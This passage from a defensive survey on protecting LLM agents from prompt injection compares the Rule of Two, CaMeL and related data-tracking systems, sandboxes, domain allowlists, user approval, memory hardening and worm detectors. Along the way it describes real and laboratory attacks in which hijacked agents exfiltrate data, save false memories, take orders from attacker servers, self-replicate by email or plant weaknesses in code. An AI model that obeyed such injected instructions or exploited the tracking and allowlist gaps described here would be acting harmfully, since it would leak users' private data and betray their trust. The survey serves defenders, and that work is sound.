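Developers can hide a lot from an agent, but not what it needs for its task. The remaining defences assume that the model may obey an attacker, so they use ordinary software or the user to control what it can do. Most of them don't have to recognise an injection, so an attacker gains little by rewording it. They can still fail, for example when a list of trusted websites goes out of date or a user approves a request without reading it.

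### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in the content, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. If the agent lacks any one of the three abilities, this kind of theft fails, even if the attacker fully controls the model.

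One of Willison's examples is a tool that connected agents to GitHub and met all three conditions by itself. It could read public issue reports, which anyone can write. It could also open private projects and propose code changes that exposed their contents.

When researchers have reported such flaws, companies have usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is harder for people who connect tools from several makers, because no single maker controls the combination. Almost any tool that contacts a web address can send data out, even if it only loads an image.

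Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, so its rule also covers harm such as an unwanted payment. An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

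Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to follow the rule. It could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first option can still fail if a trusted sender forwards a message containing an injection.

The rule applies to a whole session because injected text stays in the context after the model has read it. But Meta allows an agent to switch properties partway through. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The rule doesn't stop an agent from giving its user false information, which Meta considers a less serious harm.

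### Choosing actions before reading untrusted text

Developers can also keep all three properties and restrict how they interact. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

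| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | The content that those calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
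| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as a database search |

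Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model first commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, and only then opens the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

Map-reduce suits tasks such as ranking CVs. A separate model scores each CV, and ordinary software sorts the scores. A candidate who hides an injection in their CV may raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's. If the recruiter also wants a written comparison of the best candidates, one model has to read several CVs together, and the protection disappears unless the developer adds another pattern.

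Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific purposes. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

A fixed plan requires the user to say what they want done. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by how much the user left to outside content. Some requests specified everything, some left details such as an amount to a document, and some, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list, left the action itself open. When the action was open, 87.5% of attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request.

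Defences that restrict tool calls kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. On open-ended tasks, they often did this by allowing only tools that read data. That stops an attacker from changing anything, but it also stops the agent from doing many of the tasks that could be on the user's list.

### Instructions that wait for the next message

A plan made for one request doesn't necessarily protect the next one, so the dormant instructions that Brodt and colleagues describe get around fixed plans. The assistant reads a poisoned email while carrying out a harmless plan, and nothing unusual happens. When the user sends another message, the application makes a new plan. If the email is still in the context, the planning model reads the attacker's text before deciding what to do.

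Fixing the order of steps within each request doesn't remove the weakness, because it comes from how long the application keeps the text. The dual LLM pattern can avoid the problem if it applies to the whole conversation. The planning model then handles only a label, such as "email summary 1", and the software shows the actual summary to the user. The application could also delete untrusted text before making each new plan.

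Both solutions make conversation harder. If the user replies "do what she suggests in the second paragraph", the planning model has not been given that paragraph. Either the user has to spell out the action, or the application has to let the untrusted text influence the plan after all.

### How CaMeL handles a request

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out a flaw in the pattern and published CaMeL, a system designed to fix it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates the flaw with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

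In CaMeL, a privileged model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time:

| Step | What carries it out | What the interpreter knows about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | File tool | It came from a file that other people may have edited |
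| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | It came from the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | It came from the notes |
| Fetch the document | File tool | Where it came from and who may read it |
| Email the document | Email tool, after a check | |

The quarantined model has no tools. If the notes contain an instruction to delete files, the model can't carry it out or pass it to the privileged model. But it could follow an instruction to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. With the dual LLM pattern alone, the application would then follow its original plan and send the document to the attacker.

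CaMeL deals with this by attaching tags, called capabilities, to each value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and they carry over to anything the program calculates from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the values and their tags. For email, the policy might allow trusted recipients and ask the user about all others, including the attacker's address.

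An injection could instead change the name of the document. A policy could check whether Bob may read the substitute, but if he may, the interpreter would not block the email. Although CaMeL can prevent many kinds of theft, it cannot check whether Bob got the right document.

This design can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then never receives the notes.

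### How much useful work does CaMeL prevent?

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Ma and colleagues later tested it with other models. Compared with using no defence, CaMeL reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 70.2% to 40.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

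*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even larger gap between security and usefulness. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 of the tasks and let a small number of attacks through.

Most of the loss seems to come from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's 21 workplace-messaging tasks, and did the same with ELBA, the system that the paper introduces. The table gives the number of tasks completed without any attack:

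| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Averaged over the four models, CaMeL completed about 15 tasks without policies and five with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) likewise reports that policies halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. A better planning model can't complete tasks that a policy forbids, so newer models may not close the gap. But a real product could ask the user about some blocked actions instead of abandoning the task.

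Many of these figures come from people presenting competing systems, who had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests and may not have configured it as well as its designers would. The figures consistently show that the protection is expensive, but the amount varies.

CaMeL also takes more work to set up and run. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, added the missing descriptions to two benchmarks and describes this as a modest task that developers do once for each set of tools. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

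AgentDojo's tasks may be easier for defended agents than real work. On the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer with any of the defences that ran on it than with no defence.

### What CaMeL doesn't guarantee

CaMeL treats the user's message as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website can expose the privileged model to an injection. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL doesn't check the text it shows people. If a document contains a false instruction to forward a file, a summary of it may repeat the instruction, and an employee may follow it.

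Attackers can also tamper with data without injecting instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the boundaries between fields in a record, so that a model mistakes the attacker's text for a trusted field. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of the attacks. Every other defence tested, including CaMeL's normal mode, let through 22.2% to 50.0% of them.

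Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If an untrusted value decides which part of a program runs, the interpreter treats that part's results as untrusted too. This seems to hinder agents little, since *Language-Based Agent Control* found almost no difference in task completion between the two modes, although agents completed few tasks in either.

Garby and colleagues found that even this tracking has gaps. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable to "yes", changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low, and emails an outsider if the variable is still "yes". When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the variable as secret because a secret value caused the change. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so the variable stays unmarked and the email goes out, revealing that the balance is high.

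Another gap comes from the way CaMeL reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one bit of a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track these leaks across attempts, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. To exploit either gap, an attacker would normally need the privileged model to write a program with the right structure, which is difficult because that model doesn't read injected text.

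Tallam and Miller list other indirect channels, such as the time a program takes or the number of web requests it makes. If a program contacts a website once for every unpaid invoice, the site's owner can count the invoices without receiving any of the data.

### Later ways of tracking data

Several newer systems keep CaMeL's idea of tracking where data came from but check it differently. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software ranks sources from most to least trusted:

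trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model.

A value that the program calculates from x and y gets the rank

rank = max(rank of x, rank of y),

so one untrusted ingredient is enough to make the result untrusted. The software converts the plan into a map of every route the program could take and looks for a route that breaks a rule. One rule might be that the agent never sends a direct message to an address from an untrusted source. Another might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the software finds a forbidden route, it describes the route to the privileged model, which can write a new plan.

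Checking the plan in advance avoids half-finished tasks and wasted computing. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that CaMeL can't easily express, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close every incident report it opens. However, CaMeLoT has to approximate loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It still needs CaMeL's checks during the task, because the plan doesn't contain the actual addresses and amounts.

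Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked mathematical proof of a property called noninterference. This means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted parts of their results must have the same probabilities, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proof guarantees that the software tracks labels correctly, but a developer can still write a rule that allows something harmful.

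FIDES, an earlier system, lets the planning model choose one action at a time while hiding the tools' outputs from it. Its developers proved a similar property for one fixed way of running an agent. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES leaves some gaps to stay practical. It doesn't track secrets that affect which part of a program runs, and it has an optional exception for values with few possible options, such as yes or no.

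*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a programming language's type system, which checks what kinds of data each operation may handle. Its system needs no separate planning model and completed roughly as many tasks as CaMeL. Only one attack counted as successful. A user asked for a booking at one hotel, and an injection in the hotel's reviews recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

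Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because a mouse click has no fixed purpose as an email tool does. It could close a window or buy something, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a complete plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

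An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but can trick the agent into taking the wrong one. For example, if a plan tells the agent to close any cookie notice it finds, an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks on it and opens a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found, but they also developed attacks aimed at the weak points of both.

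### Limiting permissions and checking each action

Applications that don't track data can still restrict an agent's tools. Under least privilege, an agent gets no more access than its user has, and preferably only what the task needs. An assistant that answers questions about orders might be allowed to read one customer's orders but not change them or see anyone else's.

Permissions work better when the tools are narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of "find", a standard command for searching files that can also run code on the files it finds. A developer who gives an agent this command for searching also lets it run programs. A dedicated search tool without that feature removes the risk with almost no inconvenience to the user.

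Fixed permissions allow an action whether or not it makes sense for the current task. Progent and DRIFT instead derive their limits from the user's request. Ma and colleagues tested both systems with injections that a language model rewrote over six rounds. The model was told only how many attempts had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, 7.7% against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT.

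Fixed attacks had succeeded against DRIFT 2.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues think adaptive attacks worked better because DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and attackers can try to fool that model too. DRIFT also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent reduced it by at most seven points on any model in the main comparison.

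ROPE, which allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user, also kept attack success low and lowered task performance by at most seven points. It may therefore offer some of CaMeL's protection with a much smaller loss of performance. However, several people who worked on *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do when it runs code or handles files. It might give the agent a copy of one project folder, with no access to the internet or the rest of the computer. Even a completely hijacked agent couldn't delete the user's photographs outside that folder.

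Some agent products, including OpenClaw, use sandboxing only if the user switches it on, according to the security company Sophos. OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, an isolated environment within the same computer, but its documentation warns that this is "not a perfect security boundary".

Even a perfect boundary wouldn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions. If a sandboxed agent can send email, an injection can still make it email a confidential file.

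A hijacked agent's finished work can also cause harm outside the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious software package in the code without installing it. When the program later fails to run, the developer may install the missing package on their own machine. The agent could also write a dangerous web request into the program, which takes effect only when someone runs it.

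A quarantined model could reduce outside code and documentation to a strict list of functions, with each name limited to, for example, 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive that format, but the coding agent would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

### When a trusted domain changes hands

Applications can close many routes for stolen data by allowing links, images and web requests only to listed domains. The check is simple, and the software applies it no matter what a hijacked model writes. But it depends on the list being right, as the 2025 ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce showed.

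The security company Noma found that outsiders could hide instructions in a web form that businesses use to collect potential customers' details. When Agentforce processed the form, it followed the hidden instructions along with the legitimate ones. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Agentforce then searched the customer database for sensitive information and sent it to an outside domain through an image.

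Salesforce had a list of trusted domains that should have prevented this. But one of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired and was for sale, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products. The researchers bought it for five dollars (updategamers, 2025). The domain was still on the list, so the software let the data through.

Salesforce recovered the domain and added controls that stop its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Those controls also rely on a list of trusted domains, so the company has to keep checking who owns each one and remove those it no longer uses. A shorter list is easier to maintain and gives attackers fewer domains to take over.

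Meta suggests a stricter rule for a travel assistant that handles private data. The assistant may open only web addresses that it received from a trusted source, not ones it composed itself, because an agent can leak data by writing it into an address. The rule would probably have stopped ForcedLeak from sending data out, even with the expired domain on the list, if the agent had to build an address containing the customer data. It would also block some legitimate uses, such as filling in a search address for a particular hotel and date.

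### Asking the user

When software can't decide whether an action is safe, the usual answer is to ask the user to confirm it. This works best when the user can easily judge the request. If the confirmation shows the recipient's full address, a user who asked an assistant to email Bob will probably notice that the address belongs to a stranger. A user is much less likely to notice one malicious package among dozens in a coding project.

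Frequent approval requests make people less careful. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue as one of the system's limitations, and Willison worries that people constantly asked to approve actions will start approving everything. The evidence is mostly indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite general research on mental fatigue, and Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. These are good reasons to expect approval fatigue, but they don't show how often users approve a hijacked agent's actions or how many requests it takes before they stop reading.

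Tallam and Miller propose asking users for approval less often by sorting actions into three levels of risk. An agent could read non-sensitive data after only an automatic check. Changing something in the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data would need a quick confirmation. Sending email, transferring money and other actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders would need stronger approval, such as a second form of identification. They didn't test this on CaMeL users. An assistant that mostly sends email would still ask often, because its main job falls into the highest risk level.

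Some products are starting to ask users for approval less often. Willison reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now defaults to "auto mode", which makes fewer approval requests, on three subscription plans. Users save time and may pay more attention to the remaining requests, but they also depend more on automatic checks to catch harmful actions.

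## How can an attack be stopped from lasting and spreading?

Permissions, sandboxes and approval requests can stop a hijacked agent from doing harm, but they don't remove the attacker's text. If the text stays in a mailbox, a document store or the assistant's memory, the application can load it again later, and the attack succeeds if any one of these attempts gets past the checks.

Command and control depends closely on persistence, but lateral movement depends on it less. Five of the 11 cases of lateral movement in the survey by Brodt and colleagues had no persistence. An attack that spreads between agents during a single task needs no storage, but an email worm does because each copy has to stay in the recipient's mailbox until an assistant loads it.

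### Waiting in a document or returning in every conversation

In nine of the 17 surveyed cases where the attack persisted, the attacker's instructions were in a stored email, document or calendar entry that the application later retrieved. In six, they were in the assistant's long-term memory. In the other two, they were in a code repository in one case and in a session that stayed open in the other.

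A poisoned document can affect everyone whose application searches the same store, but only when their questions match it. A poisoned memory usually affects one user, but it returns in every conversation. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes such attacks on ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced long-term memory in 2024. A website, document or image could make the model save instructions to its memory. In an attack called SpAIware, the saved instructions made ChatGPT quietly send the user's later conversations to an outside server. Another memory made it refuse to answer anything.

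### Controlling what enters memory

MITRE's countermeasure, Memory Hardening, covers saved preferences, conversation summaries and anything else an agent keeps between sessions. In MITRE's July 2026 revision, software checks every attempt to read or change a memory and confines each memory to the right user, agent and session. It limits the memory's size and how often it can be updated. It also records the source of each update and keeps earlier versions known to be good, so that an operator can quarantine a suspicious entry or roll the memory back. Operators should watch for unusual activity, such as an agent that repeatedly updates its own memory. MITRE treats filters for malicious text as a supplement to these controls.

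Access rules alone would not have stopped SpAIware, because the user's own assistant wrote the memory during the user's session. A record of where the content came from is more useful. The application could refuse to save anything while a web page is in the context, or save it with a label that prevents it from triggering tools later. Refusing to save would also block harmless requests, such as asking the assistant to remember a recipe from a website. The label needs ordinary software to enforce it, since labels have only a weak effect on the model.

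The application can also ask the user before it saves a memory. Rehberger reports that OpenAI decided against requiring this. A confirmation that shows the exact text would expose a crude attack, because someone who asked for a summary of a PDF would probably be surprised to be asked to save a web address. It would help less against a false memory that looks ordinary, such as a new email address for the user's accountant.

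NVIDIA recommends letting users see and delete their stored memories, and loading a memory only when it is relevant to the current request. With the second measure, a poisoned memory is loaded less often because, like a poisoned document, it has to match the request. An attacker can still word it to match many requests.

Separating web browsing from memory does not always protect the memory. ChatGPT browsed with a second model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that an attacker could still insert memories through text on a website, such as comments under a news article. The advisory lists the flaw as unpatched.

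### Cleaning document stores

An application can filter documents before storing them, when it retrieves them, or in a separate scan of the whole store. A separate scan doesn't have to be fast, and the operator can repeat it when researchers publish a new kind of attack. But it has the same weaknesses as any other filter.

Another approach is for the assistant to store fewer emails. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) consider keeping only emails from known senders, or only those the user wrote or answered. Both rules would keep out a stranger's first message, as long as the user doesn't reply to it. They work badly once an attack is spreading, because the next copy comes from a colleague's account. They also leave the assistant with less information for its answers.

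Developers can also divide the document store. In dual-stream retrieval, the application searches safety-critical instructions and general documents separately, so a poisoned forum post cannot take the place of a validated safety procedure. Brodt and colleagues note that malicious text can still enter through the general documents. NVIDIA suggests processing untrusted posts and internal documents in separate model calls. The poisoned post stays in the database and may still hijack the model that reads it, but that call contains no internal documents to leak.

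Frequent resets remove an attacker's instructions from the running system. One such defence, ADA, continually restarts the application's instances and changes its storage keys. However, a reset helps only if it covers the place where the instructions are stored. If they are in an email, a restarted assistant will read them again the next time it searches the mailbox.

### Cutting off new orders

Rehberger demonstrated one of the two surveyed cases of command and control through prompts alone, and described it in *AI Domination*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The security company Varonis found the other in Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot and described it in *Reprompt* (2026).

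| | ChatGPT ZombAI, 2024 | Reprompt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the first instructions arrived | A web page that the user opened with ChatGPT | A link to Copilot that filled in the prompt |
| What kept them active | Long-term memory | A session that stayed valid after the user closed the chat |
| Where new orders came from | Numbered posts on GitHub | The attacker's server |
| Safeguard that failed | A list of safe domains, which included GitHub | A check on outgoing data, which covered only the first request |
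| Vendor's response | No fix reported for the whole chain | Microsoft patched it |

In September 2024, OpenAI closed the route SpAIware used to send data out of its iOS and macOS apps. Rehberger then found other permitted domains he could use. He reported the ZombAI attack in early October and recommended confirming new memories, revising the domain check, and disabling automatic tool calls once a chat contains untrusted data. Varonis reported its attack in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product.

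Reprompt only loosely fits the rule that command and control needs persistence. Its instructions did not survive into a new session, so controls on long-term memory would not have stopped it. Ending the session when the user closed the chat might have stopped it sooner. Varonis recommends that safeguards also cover repeated and follow-up requests.

ZombAI shows that attackers can exploit a list of trusted domains even when no registration has expired. A reputable company owned GitHub, but anyone can post there. Rehberger received stolen data through a cloud storage service that was also on a permitted domain, where he could rent space and read the access log. A safer rule would consider who can write to a page or read its logs, as well as who owns the domain.

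Attackers have used an AI company's own service in the same way. MITRE lists a real espionage case from 2025 in which ordinary malware called SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's API. A company that used OpenAI's products could not have blocked that traffic by domain without also losing access to those products.

Disabling tools after the application reads untrusted data might not stop ZombAI's stored instruction, which could start a fetch at the beginning of a new conversation, before the user had opened any web page. The rule would work only if the application recorded that the memory came from a web page and treated it as untrusted from then on.

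### An email worm in the laboratory

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one system to another. Cohen and colleagues built one for AI email assistants and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. It spreads through a message containing a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the message into the reply, and a harmful task, such as collecting private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the message. When a later search retrieves it, the assistant may copy all of it into an email to another person, whose assistant also stores it.

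In tests with emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, about one in five emails that the model generated compromised another assistant. The researchers ran the worm only against an application they had built. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the tests show the attack is feasible, and that the researchers did not observe such a worm spreading on public email systems. The victim didn't have to click anything, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

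Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that the worm must copy itself to spread. It compares the assistant's draft with each email in the context, using three standard measures of shared wording. A small classifier takes the highest score on each measure and flags the draft if it is too similar to one of the emails. The application then warns the user before sending it. The detector is fast and costs little to run because it needs no extra call to a language model.

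The detector caught every worm in the test set and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. At that rate, if one email in 1,000 carried a worm, only about 6% of the alarms would be real. The detector also separated worms from harmless replies well when the researchers changed the harmful task or used 20 other jailbreaks. It did less well on Hillary Clinton's published emails, where its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the measures used.

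Cohen and colleagues did not test attackers who were trying to avoid the detector. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a later public version of the detector, on reworded instructions. In chains of three email agents, a planted instruction told each agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Each agent received a new number, so copying an old answer did not count. A first reply counted as infectious only if both of the next two agents did the new sum.

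With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 chains met this standard, and DonkeyRail missed eight of them. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies:

| What the user asked for | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|
| An ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 |
| A paraphrase | 2 of 48 |
| An exact quotation | 37 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 |

Half of these requests asked for copied text, probably far more than in most people's email, so the overall rate of 36% is not an estimate for normal use. The result for ordinary replies is much better. But with the threshold raised to avoid false alarms, the detector caught only one of the 19 infectious replies and still flagged 15 legitimate ones.

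Rewording can defeat the comparison, because an instruction can keep its effect with little of its original wording. Forwarding and quoting cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Xiao also points out that one company's policy may allow a reply that another's forbids, so comparing texts cannot determine whether a reply is allowed.

The other model in Xiao's test, GPT-6.1 Sol, never carried out the planted instruction. It used more reasoning than Luna, and the test involved only one kind of instruction, so the result doesn't show that newer models are immune to worms.

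### How good does a worm detector have to be?

Cohen and colleagues set their detector to catch every worm, but stopping an outbreak doesn't require perfection. Suppose a contaminated assistant sends m emails to people with clean assistants before somebody repairs it. If a share p of those emails would infect the recipient and the detector misses a share q of the infectious ones, the average number of new infections is

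R = m × p × q.

The worm tends to die out if R, the average number of assistants that each infected assistant infects, is below 1, and to spread if R is above 1. In the laboratory, one in five infectious emails infected another assistant. At that rate, an assistant that sends 20 infectious emails infects four others if there is no detector. A detector that misses 42% of infectious emails, as DonkeyRail did, reduces R to about 1.7, so the worm still tends to spread. If operators also repair each assistant after ten emails instead of 20, R falls to about 0.8.

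These numbers come from two different experiments and only illustrate the relationship, but they show why fast repair can matter as much as accurate detection. The calculation also assumes that every assistant has the detector. If only half did, the others could keep spreading the worm.

### Agents that infect other agents

Later demonstrations moved from email to agents that can edit files and run code. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a worm on a widely used agent system with five different models. The worm succeeded in 63% of attempts overall and continued to spread over several steps. The system's built-in sandbox stopped the infection completely, but in a survey of publicly visible configurations, few users had switched it on. The paper recommends that developers ship agents with restrictive settings by default.

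*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent systems through files that agents save and later reload. Xiao notes that the worm is designed to keep its instructions working after an agent summarises, paraphrases or compresses them. A tool that looks for copied wording would therefore be poorly suited to detecting it. Developers could instead prevent an agent from changing the files it loads at startup, or require approval for each change.

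A demonstration on the agent OpenClaw in February 2026 shows why those files matter. According to MITRE, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a script, which added lasting instructions to its future system prompts. The researchers could then send the agent new commands. Unlike the two earlier cases, which relied on prompts alone, this attack needed code to establish itself.

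Attacks can also persist and spread through code repositories. AgentHopper, which Rehberger presented in December 2025, used repositories both to store its instructions and to reach other developers' coding agents. Human review of code changes helps, but Brodt and colleagues cite another demonstration in which a hijacked assistant added a hidden weakness that passed review.

An attacker can reach many agents without self-copying text. In January 2026 a researcher published a poisoned "skill" (an add-on for OpenClaw) in a public registry. MITRE reports that 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The researcher used the access only to warn them.

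ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that the security company Radware published in the same month, spreads in another way. A malicious email makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emails the same message to each address. Brodt and colleagues list the attack as self-replicating, but ChatGPT never writes a copy of the message, so the Virtual Donkey would have nothing to detect. Blocking ChatGPT from sending the addresses to the server would stop the spread.

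OpenAI released a fix on 16 December 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. This also makes it harder for an email to lead the agent to new instructions.

### Finding every copy afterwards

Suppose a poisoned email arrives on 1 May. On 3 May the user asks for a summary of recent messages, and the assistant reads the email and saves a false memory. The operator discovers the email on 10 May and deletes it, but the false memory remains. Rolling all of the assistant's memory back to 2 May would remove the false memory, along with everything useful the assistant has saved since.

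A text search might not find the memory either, because the assistant may have reworded the instruction. The operator needs to trace the data instead. They start with the poisoned email and list every model call that had it in context, everything those calls wrote, every later call that read any of those items, and so on until the list stops growing. They can then quarantine everything on the list and restore the harmless entries after checking them.

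This works only if the application kept the necessary records before the attack. NVIDIA recommends tracking data throughout its life and logging which sources went into each answer. MITRE asks for the source and history of each memory, and for an audit of reads and writes that matter to security. Neither gives a complete list of what to log, but the attacks described above suggest what an operator would need:

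| Event | What to record | Why it matters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The application stores a document or email | Its source, time of arrival and an identifier | Shows when the attack began and who else received it |
| The model produces an answer | Identifiers of everything in its context, including memories | Shows which conversations the text may have influenced |
| The agent changes a memory or file | The old and new versions, the model call responsible and any approval | Allows the operator to undo one change |
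| The agent fetches a page | The address and the text it received | Preserves orders that the attacker may later delete |
| The agent sends a message or publishes code | The recipient or location, and the model call responsible | Shows whom to warn |

Logs need to include the text an agent fetches, which is easy to overlook. In the Reprompt attack, nearly all the instructions came from the attacker's server after the first prompt, so a log of the user's prompts would not have shown what was stolen. The logs also have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. They will contain private messages, so an operator has to protect them and decide how long to keep them. If the logs go back only 30 days, an instruction planted two months ago may be impossible to trace.

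Tracing where the poisoned data went can produce a very long list, because a busy assistant may have read the email many times. Most of what it wrote afterwards will be harmless. Keeping users' memories and documents separate shortens the list. Before cleaning up the items on it, the operator should stop the assistant from fetching pages, saving memories and sending messages, since any copy they miss could otherwise contaminate the system again.

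If the attacker ran code, the operator has to treat the computer as compromised, rebuild it and replace any passwords the agent could reach, because deleting text is not enough. MITRE recommends starting sandboxes from a clean image before each run, which makes rebuilding easier when the agent keeps nothing important in the sandbox.

Copies outside the operator's control are harder to remove. A company can't delete an email from a customer's mailbox, and removing a malicious change from a shared repository leaves it in copies that developers have already downloaded. In July 2025 an outsider added destructive instructions for an AI agent to the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. According to MITRE, the instructions entered the code on 13 July and a public release on 17 July. Amazon identified the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn that release and published a clean one by 25 July. The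 instructions never ran because the attacker made a syntax error.

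## Do several layers stop an attack that one layer misses?

Brodt and colleagues advise developers to defend every stage of an attack, so that an injection that gets past one defence can still fail at the next. This works best when the defences have different weaknesses and don't interfere with one another. Both conditions were hard to meet in experiments from 2026, where similar filters tended to miss the same attacks and some combinations of defences left an agent unable to do its job.

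### One email against several safeguards

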